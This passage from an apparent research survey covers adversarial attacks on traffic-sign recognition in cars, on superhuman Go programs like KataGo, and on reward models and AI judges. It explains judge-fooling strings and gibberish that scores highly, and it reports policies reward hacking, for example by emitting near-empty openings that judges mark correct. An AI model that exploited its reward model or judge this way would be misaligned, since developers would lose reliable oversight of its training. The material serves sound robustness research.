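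Part of the gap may come from how cars remember signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are m such moments and the attack works at each with probability x, independently of the others, then

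- a hidden sign stays hidden with probability x^m, and
- a fake sign appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m.

If x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%, but a laboratory test that averaged over the moments would give 50% for both. When Wang, Xie and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to hiding attacks on six research models, the average success rate fell from 39% to 13%.

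However, memory does not explain the differences between the cars, because the car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. The low speed may also have helped the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so its camera has many more chances to detect the sign at the lower speed. The same attacks might work better at ordinary road speeds.

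The formula predicts that making a false sign appear is easier than hiding a real one, and a later test supports this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports driving two commercial cars past designs meant to be mistaken for signs, ten times in each situation. The cars displayed the false sign 97% of the time. Only 21% of people who viewed the designs thought they showed a real sign. This matters because recognising a convincing copy of a sign would not be the relevant mistake. The researchers recorded what the cars displayed, but tested unnecessary emergency stops only in a simulator.

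### People compared with automated search

Finding failures by hand takes a lot of work, and it takes more as the model improves. At 26 minutes each, finding 1,000 failures of Redwood's final classifier would take more than 400 hours, not counting the time to label them. The automated copy/paste search, by contrast, examined 5,100 pairs of categories without anyone choosing the objects. The time people need to find a failure is still a useful measure of robustness if the expected attacker is a person working by hand. But it depends on who is trying, so times from different groups are harder to compare than amounts of computation.

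Automated search also needs a way to score its results. In the copy/paste experiments, the photographs already had labels. Redwood had no automatic way to recognise an injury, which is partly why its attempt to train a language model as an attacker failed. The researchers rewarded the attacker for passages on which two classifiers disagreed, but many of these were harmless passages that one classifier had wrongly rejected. The attacker also became repetitive. Ziegler and colleagues point out that any model able to recognise injuries better than their classifier would itself be a better classifier. But testers can still use such a model to score attacks when it is too slow or expensive to screen every message, and much more capable language models are now available for this.

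Human attackers can also lack variety. Redwood's contractors repeated their favourite tricks, while researchers with different ideas found flagrant injuries that the classifier missed. Adding people with different approaches may therefore help more than adding hours, which is one argument for public bounties on safety classifiers. Programs can try objects that nobody would think of, but they are limited to the images and the kind of change that their designers chose.

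How realistic an attack is depends more on how it is tested than on whether a person or a program found it. People wrote the passages that fooled Redwood's classifier, yet many of them don't resemble anything in a normal story. Programs generated the sign attacks, but the researchers tested them on real cars in daylight. Such tests are slow. Wang, Xie and colleagues needed over two hours per car to test each sign three times, and they estimate that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change too much for a fair comparison.

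## Adversarial strategies against superhuman Go programs

Tests on Go programs need no judge because the result of the game shows whether an attack worked. The best programs also play far better than any human, so attacking them tests whether excellent average performance makes a system hard to defeat deliberately.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. Players may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

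### KataGo and its search

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest freely available Go program when researchers began attacking it. It learns by self-play, training a neural network on millions of games it plays against itself. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates who will win.

Before each move, KataGo uses the network to explore a tree of possible continuations. From a position x, the search follows the move that leads to the position c with the highest value of

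V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c)).

V(c) is the average of the network's estimates for c and the positions explored after it, p(c) is the probability the network gives to the move, N counts the positions explored so far from a given point onwards, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. KataGo then usually plays the move it has explored most. It can still play a bad move after a long search if the network gives that move a high probability and also overestimates the positions that follow.

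Search per move is measured in visits, each of which adds about one position to the search tree. With one visit, KataGo plays the network's choice without searching and is already about as strong as a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues, who attacked KataGo, estimate that it becomes superhuman at around 128 visits.

### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary with a modified version of KataGo's training method. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, called the victim. It trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to beat the victim rather than imitate it.

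When the adversary searched ahead, it chose its own moves by the usual rule but drew the victim's replies from the victim's network, which required grey-box access. These predictions are accurate for a victim that does not search, but a victim that searches plays better than they predict. A more accurate version runs a full search for each predicted reply, which would take about 4,096 times as much computation per prediction against a victim with 4,096 visits.

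The adversary started from random weights, so it would have lost almost every game against the full-strength program and learned little. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved it to a later version whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the latest version playing without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits. The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's and needed about 2% as much computation to evaluate a position.

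### The passing trick

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It took one corner of the board and left a few stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. Human players would normally agree that such stones were doomed and remove them before counting. The computer rules used here have no such step, and an empty area that borders stones of both colours counts for neither player. KataGo passed without capturing the stray stones, and the adversary then passed too, ending the game with the adversary ahead.

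The adversarial strategy worked in 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. At KataGo's last move, its network predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, but it lost by about 86.

KataGo made a real error in these games, although a sensible person might have played the same way. Wang and colleagues point out that they had switched off its options for human-style play, and that it lost under rules it had trained on. The error is narrow, however. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used eight visits, and the attack stopped working at 32.

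The researchers also patched KataGo with a hand-written rule that stopped it from passing while it still had useful moves, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But the patch created a new weakness in standoffs where whichever player moves first loses stones. The right move there is to pass, which the patched program could not do. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs. It consistently beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original.

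### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained an adversary from scratch against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness. A typical game goes as follows:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds the group with its own stones, which join up to form a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
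4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo often has many chances to save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside. Someone who had played Go for a few months might see the danger. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

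The attack also works on KataGo without the passing patch. More search helps KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The win rate at that level comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% is high against a program that no human could expect to beat in normal play.

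To test how much search helps, a Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each that KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of them. However, the fully trained adversary set longer traps, averaging 8.4 moves from the decisive mistake to the capture, compared with 6.4 in games against a victim with less search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

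Training the adversary took about 2,223 Nvidia V100 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and a later estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers the share to 10%. The adversary played fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo, but each game took a lot of compute because of the victim's search.

The adversary is a poor Go player by ordinary standards. A novice on the research team beat it, and a public copy that played more than 2,300 games on an online server was ranked at about beginner level.

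### Other programs and human players

The adversary also beat programs it had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both at superhuman settings. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never win such games, and the adversary was still predicting its opponents' replies as if they were KataGo.

People adapted the attack more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo, then the strongest program available on a public Go server. He even beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically any opponent. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits.

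Other players have since reproduced the attack. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable alongside KataGo. Human players could use the attack on these programs without seeing their weights or playing thousands of practice games, so keeping a program private would not have protected it.

### Training on hand-made positions

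In December 2022, Wu began adversarial training of KataGo against the cyclic attack. He spent hours preparing positions with rings, including pairs that differed only in details such as the number of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from these positions, so that the program could learn about rings without getting worse at ordinary Go.

At first, the network improved mostly on positions close to the final capture. Wu, writing as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, explained that the learning would take time to spread back to earlier positions. He thought the program was "probably still quite exploitable" by someone who set the trap further ahead.

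By May 2023, KataGo had improved enough that the original adversary won only 5.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and none of 400 when it used 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days. The retrained adversary used a slightly different cyclic attack and won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000. Its win rate against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits fell from 97% to 56%.

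*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The last column of the table gives each adversary's total training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, as a percentage of the victim's. A share of 100% would be unimpressive, because that much compute could train a copy of the victim, which would win half its games.

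| Victim | Adversary's strategy | Victim's visits | Win rate | Share of victim's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
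| Program trained for nine rounds | Cyclic, from a ninth round of attack | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Program trained for nine rounds | Cyclic, from a ninth round of attack | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Program trained for nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In February 2024, after Tseng and colleagues had beaten the December version, Wu added positions from both of their attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to zero, and the cyclic attack's at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%. But a new adversary that built larger rings won 75% of its games against the retrained version. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, so these win rates may not apply to current versions.

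### The gift attack

To encourage a different strategy, Tseng and colleagues started training one adversary from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had settled on the cyclic attack. The new adversary learned to make KataGo give away two stones needlessly.

The exchange looks harmless because KataGo would normally recapture a stone immediately. But the adversary arranges the board so that recapturing would repeat an earlier position, which Go's superko rule forbids. A nearby group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead then survives, which is disastrous for KataGo. A human player could avoid the trap by not offering the stones.

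KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the experiments, describes this as a blind spot only two or three moves deep. The same shape is common in ordinary games and almost always harmless, and the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. He suspects the network learned to ignore a rule that hardly ever matters.

Search usually exposes the trap because it is so short, and the attack's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. The gift adversary won no games against the original KataGo or the vision transformer, even when those systems used only four visits. However, Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, so the adversary may have specialised in steering the December 2023 version into them.

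### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The hand-made positions covered only attacks that people had already seen, so Tseng and colleagues tried iterated adversarial training. In each round, they trained the victim against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. They ran nine rounds, starting with the original KataGo and the original cyclic adversary. While the victim was training, it played 18% of its games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength.

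Each new victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, but it rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries were weak players. The final victim also beat all the earlier adversaries and was only slightly weaker than the original KataGo at ordinary Go.

The adversary from the last round of attack, which no victim had trained against, won 42% of games when the victim used 65,536 visits, although it had trained only against victims using up to 512. It also won 36% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits, despite never having trained against that version.

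Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary without using any of the intermediate victims, as an outside attacker might. It won 81% of games against a victim using 512 visits but only 4% against one using 4,096. The adversary used 600 visits in these tests, but searching more than the 512-visit victim can explain only part of its success, because it still won 13% of games with no search at all.

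All the adversaries in the nine rounds used cyclic attacks, which differed in where the ring formed and what was inside it. A person who knew how to stop one could almost certainly stop the others, but the victims had to learn each variation largely from scratch.

More rounds might have worked better. Compute was limited, and several of the middle adversaries had poor win rates at 16 visits or more, so the next victim had only a weak attack to learn from. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, so a victim could train on many more of them.

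### A vision transformer

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs probably all use convolutional networks, which represent the board by combining information from neighbouring points. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. If convolution caused the weakness, a transformer-based program should not have it.

Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program entirely by self-play. They estimate that it reaches the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits and surpasses them at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals.

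The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The adversary's total compute was 467% of the victim's, mostly because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 20,000 for the original KataGo. The high percentage therefore does not mean that transformers are harder to attack.

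The researchers also built an 11-by-11 board position that contained a ring and that black should win. With 512 visits, the transformer gave white an 80% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate dropped to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the original position correctly.

### What the defences achieved

Both forms of adversarial training made known attacks largely ineffective with relatively little compute. Across the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A developer who faced only a fixed list of attacks could therefore train against all of them.

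New attacks also required more compute. Winning between 59% and 75% of games at 4,096 visits took an adversary about 750 GPU-days of training against the original KataGo with the passing patch, 4,476 against the December 2023 version, 3,671 against the May 2024 version and 7,337 against the program trained for nine rounds. But these totals include the training of earlier adversaries, so someone who already had one could skip most of that training. Tseng and colleagues needed only 293 more GPU-days to beat the May 2024 version when they started from an existing adversary.

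The extra protection mainly helped when the victim searched deeply. After about 500 GPU-days of training, the separately trained adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits against the program trained for nine rounds. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to beat the undefended KataGo. The new adversary's progress at higher search levels then stalled, but this is weak evidence of safety, because the original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

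Pelrine could still carry out several attacks by hand. He beat the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the large ring. Another cyclic strategy took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and he managed the gift attack only against KataGo without search. He found the vision transformer the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits.

### Why do the programs misjudge rings?

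In a 2023 comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer offered an explanation based on the network's architecture and training data. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to count the group's liberties. A convolutional network could do this by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring-shaped group, the information would return to where it started, and the network might count the same liberties again. A ring with three liberties could then look as safe as a group with six. Since this method would give the right answer in more than 99.9% of positions, training would put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. He was more than 70% confident that convolution and a shortage of examples were the main reasons.

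There is good evidence that rings themselves confuse the network. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed only in whether one stone completed a ring, and found that the activity of a few parts of the network differed sharply between them. Adversarial training altered the same parts. These results help locate the error but do not show whether the architecture or the training caused it.

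The transformer experiment shows that convolution is not necessary for the weakness. Tseng and colleagues considered whether their 16-layer transformer was too shallow to follow a large ring, but they think a slightly deeper one would not help, because theirs was also vulnerable on 13-by-13 boards. They do not rule out that a much deeper network or a different architecture would help.

Architecture may still affect how severe the weakness is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 of Wang and colleagues' games, the measured probability of a successful attack was 70% for a purely convolutional network and 24% for the combined one. The games came from a known adversary, so the result does not show how the combined network would fare against an adversary trained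 to beat it.

Self-play is another possible cause. A program that always plays against itself may never learn to punish a mistake that both sides make. Rings are rare in its games, and they vary in many ways, such as their size, the group inside them and the liberties of the surrounding stones. The developer argues in his comment on *Beyond the Board* that the network does not generalize well enough from ordinary fights to these cases. More self-play did not solve the problem for the vision transformer, which became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it grew stronger.

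However, Ju and colleagues trained both of their 19-by-19 Go networks on a million human games, without self-play. The 70% attack probability for their convolutional network suggests that a shortage of rings in the training data can produce the weakness even when the data comes from people. Self-play could still make the shortage worse.

Tseng and colleagues' experiments do not establish whether the problem lies in this style of self-play or in deep learning more generally. The networks can learn to judge rings correctly, as KataGo did for the attacks in its training data, but they do not reliably generalise to new variations. Training a program against varied opponents, including some that specialise in finding its mistakes, would help test the role of self-play. If a newly trained adversary could still beat the program with a cyclic attack, self-play against a single opponent would be a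 less likely explanation.

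## Adversarial inputs to reward models and AI judges

Testers of reward models need pairs of responses whose correct order they already know, because they have no game result to check the model against. The weakest tests edit these pairs by fixed rules, and stronger ones search for failures in the particular model being tested.

### Fixed transformations

RewardBench is a standard benchmark for reward models. Each item contains a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a model's accuracy is the share of items on which it prefers the better response. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered these items in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. It compared rankings rather than scores because some alterations can justify a lower score. Stray quotation marks, for example, make both responses slightly worse, but by the same amount.

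The changes are of three kinds:

- Controlled changes follow a template that preserves the meaning. Examples are putting quotation marks around the text, or encoding the prompt by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet and explaining the code.
- Naturalistic changes imitate everyday noise, such as paraphrases, typing errors, and letters swapped for identical-looking ones from other alphabets.
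- Targeted changes apply to one subject. In Python items, for example, Wu and colleagues added misleading comments, or pasted the other response's code after the final "return", where it never runs.

They tested ten leading reward models. The table gives the accuracy of three of them before and after some of the changes. The first two models score each response separately, while the third reads both and picks one:

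| Change | Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | InternLM2, 20 billion | Skywork-Critic, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks added | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Lookalike letters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Prompt in shifted letters | 91% → 66% | 92% → 68% | 95% → 86% |
| Maths answer formats swapped | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
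| Misleading code comments | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |
| Other response's code pasted in | 93% → 15% | 96% → 39% | 99% → 49% |

Some of these models scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. The misleading comments label every line of the correct program "bad" and every line of the wrong one "good". When Wu and colleagues added "bad" to both programs, none of the three models lost more than two percentage points, so the misleading effect came from the contrast between the labels.

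The maths result exposes a fault in RewardBench. Every correct maths response in the benchmark has its final answer in a box and every incorrect one has it under a heading, so a model can rank them by layout alone.

Some of the drops may be fair. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of paraphrases by hand, and a model that cannot decode the shifted letters cannot read the question. But a failure to decode would not explain why one model fell from 92% to 28% on the encoded prompts, because guessing would have scored about 50%.

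Wu and colleagues also trained a more robust model. For each training response y with a known score s, they generated a paraphrase ỹ and minimised

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))².

The second term penalises the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. On the benchmark's harder chat items, this reduced the average drop in accuracy from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points, and it also helped with other kinds of change. Part of the improvement is an artefact, because the model trained with this term started from a lower accuracy, 66.4% compared with 70.6% for the ordinary model. On the changed items, it was right 57.7% of the time, only 3.6 points more than the ordinary model.

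### Near-empty answers to AI judges

Developers also use AI judges, language models that give their verdicts in text. A judge may assess one response, compare two or rank several (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*). When a policy trains on questions with known answers, the judge typically receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, then outputs "yes" or "no", and the policy receives a reward for a "yes".

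Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run in which the policy stopped solving problems. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openings such as "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct. The researchers then gave a range of judges ten near-empty responses to questions from five benchmarks. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were openings such as "Solution". None of them answers anything, so every "yes" is a false positive:

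| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for any response and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (specialised judge) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
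| Multi-sub RM (specialised judge) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM, 7 billion (retrained by Zhao and colleagues) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Larger judges were not reliably better. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest had the lowest false-positive rate, but its verdicts barely agreed with people's. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had fairly low false-positive rates and agreed well with people, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

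Capable judges may produce false positives because they solve the problem themselves, find that their solution matches the reference answer, and output "yes" without properly checking the response. Removing the question from the judge's instructions gave results consistent with this explanation. The largest Qwen2.5 model's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on a set of school arithmetic problems. On open-ended reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need the question to assess such answers.

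Having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably help. It reduced the largest model's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

To make Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by a language model, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They checked that none of the ten test responses was among the fragments, then added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judge still matched GPT-4o in agreement with people. The fragments account for only part of the improvement over the starting Qwen2.5 model's 12.6% rate, because Multi-sub RM, trained from the same model on the same 160,000 examples without the fragments, already averaged 1.1%.

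These judges are now old, and some newer ones are harder to fool. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried 14 empty or meaningless answers on seven openly available judges. A Qwen model released in 2026 accepted essentially only one of the answers.

### Differences between model families

Zhao and colleagues chose their ten responses by hand, while *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) automated the search. Its program lists strings of up to seven tokens that the judge's own model gives a high probability of following the question, submits each as a complete answer, and keeps those that the judge accepts. For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, at least one string fooled the judge on more than 90% of the questions. That result reflects the best of many strings tried on each combination, 936 in one case. The median success rate of a single string was 30.3%.

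The strings worked better on some model families than on others. When Li and colleagues appended them to a wrong solution instead of submitting them alone, the average false-positive rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a specialised judge built on a Llama model, and 27.5% for a small general-purpose Llama model. It was at most 23% for the general-purpose Qwen and Gemma models.

The causes also differed between judges. Omni-Judge was mostly vulnerable to strings containing formatting markers, such as those that separate conversation turns. Excluding strings that contained markers or words such as "correct" lowered its false-positive rate from 30.4% to 1.4%, so an operator could protect it fairly well by cleaning its inputs. The same filter barely helped a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, whose rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. The word "Okay" alone made this judge accept between 50% and 87%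 of wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

Master-RM almost never accepted the ten original responses, but it accepted at least one of the new strings on 2% to 10% of questions. Some increase was expected because there were many more new strings than original ones. Even so, the near-zero rate on the original test overstated Master-RM's robustness.

### Searching with gradients

Some reward models, called process reward models, score each step of a solution as well as the result. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models with increasingly strong attacks. Rewording a solution usually changed the score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, one of the models gave it nearly the same score as before.

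They then used gradients to find 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. With the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The tokens also worked on problems that the search had not used. With a larger model from the same family, the score reached only 0.35.

The search failed against a third model, from the Qwen family, lowering the score it gave from 0.66 to 0.44. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the model's scores being combined so that a solution gets the score of its worst step. However, the search may simply have been poor, since it ended below its starting score. When they trained a policy against the same model, the policy learned to score well by writing so little that there were hardly any errors to detect.

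### Training an attacker on disagreement

A trained attacker can write entirely new responses, but it needs some way to tell a bad response that the reward model overrates from a good one that deserves its score. Bukharin and colleagues use a second reward model for this. Their method, Adv-RM, works as follows:

1. Take the target reward model R₁ and a second reward model R₂, and put their scores on the same scale.
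2. For each prompt x, set a minimum T(x) equal to the average score that R₁ gives to an ordinary language model's responses.
3. Train a copy of that language model by reinforcement learning. If its response scores above T(x) on R₁, its reward is R₁ − λR₂. Otherwise its reward is R₁ minus a constant large enough to make this the worse outcome.
4. Keep the responses that pass the minimum and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.

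Suppose λ is 10 and the minimum is 0. A good response that scores 2 on both models earns a reward of 2 − 20 = −18. A response that scores 1 on R₁ and −3 on R₂ earns 1 + 30 = 31, so the attacker learns to write more responses like it. Without the minimum, a bad response that scores −4 on both models would earn even more, −4 + 40 = 36, even though both scored it correctly. In one experiment, the attack succeeded 93% of the time with all its parts, 16% when R₁ and R₂ had equal weight, and never without the minimum.

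Disagreement is useful because two reward models trained on similar preferences tend to agree about responses like those in their training data but extrapolate differently to other responses. The starting language model's responses are usually reasonable, so a response very unlike them is probably bad. Disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's responses. This is partly because the attacker was trained to lower R₂, which is itself a measure of quality.

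Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, and with ordinary policy training continued for three times the best number of steps. The table gives the share of pairs in which people disagreed with the target reward model's preference:

| Target reward model | TextFooler | Prolonged training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 100% |
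| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% |

People judged only about 50 pairs per method, but the differences are large. The older attack does badly because small edits rarely change which response is better. AI judges sometimes gave very different results from people. For the 70-billion-parameter target, Adv-RM's success rate was 71% according to one judge and 24% according to another. Bukharin and colleagues point out that adversarial responses may fool the judges too.

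The attacker found a different weakness in each model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, while Nemotron-4 overrated text without punctuation. Attacks found on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others.

For adversarial training, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 adversarial responses with ordinary ones of above-average score. The attack was accurate enough that they needed no human labels. They then trained a new reward model from scratch on the original data plus these pairs, and repeated the process. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one. In a simulated setting, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that training stayed safe for longer. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made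 the results worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too alike. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

### High scores for gibberish

Adv-RM's attacker almost never generates pure gibberish, because it starts as a language model that writes fluent text, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the attacker produces. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction by scrambling the attacker's output before passing it to the reward model.

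A language model produces token numbers, which a fixed vocabulary turns into text. In one version of the attack, the researchers looked up the attacking model's numbers in a different model's vocabulary, so each number stood for an unrelated piece of text. In the other, they shuffled the vocabulary once and kept that shuffle throughout. Fluent responses therefore became nonsense from the first attempt. The reward model scored this nonsense, and reinforcement learning trained the attacking model to produce numbers that led to higher scores. The attack needed only the scores, not the reward model's weights.

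The main target was a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues compared the gibberish with answers written by GPT-5 to the same 100 prompts:

| Responses | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish, other model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% |

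Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 26-point lead means that a person would almost certainly prefer the gibberish. One winning response to a request for a short story about a girl and her dog consisted of repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages. Both versions also worked against a Qwen reward model, which scored 97.9% and 92.9% of the gibberish responses above GPT-5's answer.

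The model gave random tokens low scores, so the problem was not simply that it had never learned to reject nonsense, which a few random examples in training might fix. It handled gibberish well on average but terribly in the worst case, so a tester who tried only random strings would have found no problem. Scrambling alone was not enough to earn a high score either. Before training, the shuffled responses averaged −18.15, and only about 1% beat GPT-5's answer.

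The high scores depended on the full response. With the other model's vocabulary, responses cut to 1,792 tokens scored about +7 on average, while the full 2,048-token responses scored above +30. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model reacts to these patterns only when they are long enough. However, the ending may matter more than the length, since reward models usually calculate the score from their state at the last token. Cutting a response short changes both, so this comparison can't show which one matters more.

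### Benchmark rank and robustness

The Skywork model that preferred gibberish had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark. In Wu and colleagues' study, the most accurate scoring model on the original RewardBench lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

Larger reward models are not reliably more robust either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available reward models on pairs of a good response and one altered to exploit a known weakness. The models ranked the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but some did worse than chance on particular kinds of alteration. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds.

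A benchmark score can also barely change or even fall when robustness improves. Adv-RM's retraining increased the number of usable training steps two- to threefold but raised the RewardBench score only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase training lowered accuracy on all four parts of RewardBench but raised accuracy on the altered items in three of them.

Lyu and colleagues found that AI judges with high test accuracy can still be exploited. One judge had 97.9% accuracy on an ordinary test and another had 93.3%. On hard problems, policies learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three training runs and the less accurate one in only one. The study covered too few judges to show that accuracy makes a judge easier to exploit, but a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a model will withstand a search for exploits.

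### Would a policy ever produce gibberish?

This particular gibberish is almost certainly irrelevant to training when the policy starts from fluent text and is penalized for drifting, because such a policy would never produce it. Suppose the starting policy gives each of the response's 2,048 tokens a probability of one in 100,000. With β = 0.1, a policy that always gave this response would incur a penalty of about 2,360 points to gain 26. Zhang and colleagues, however, switched the penalty off.

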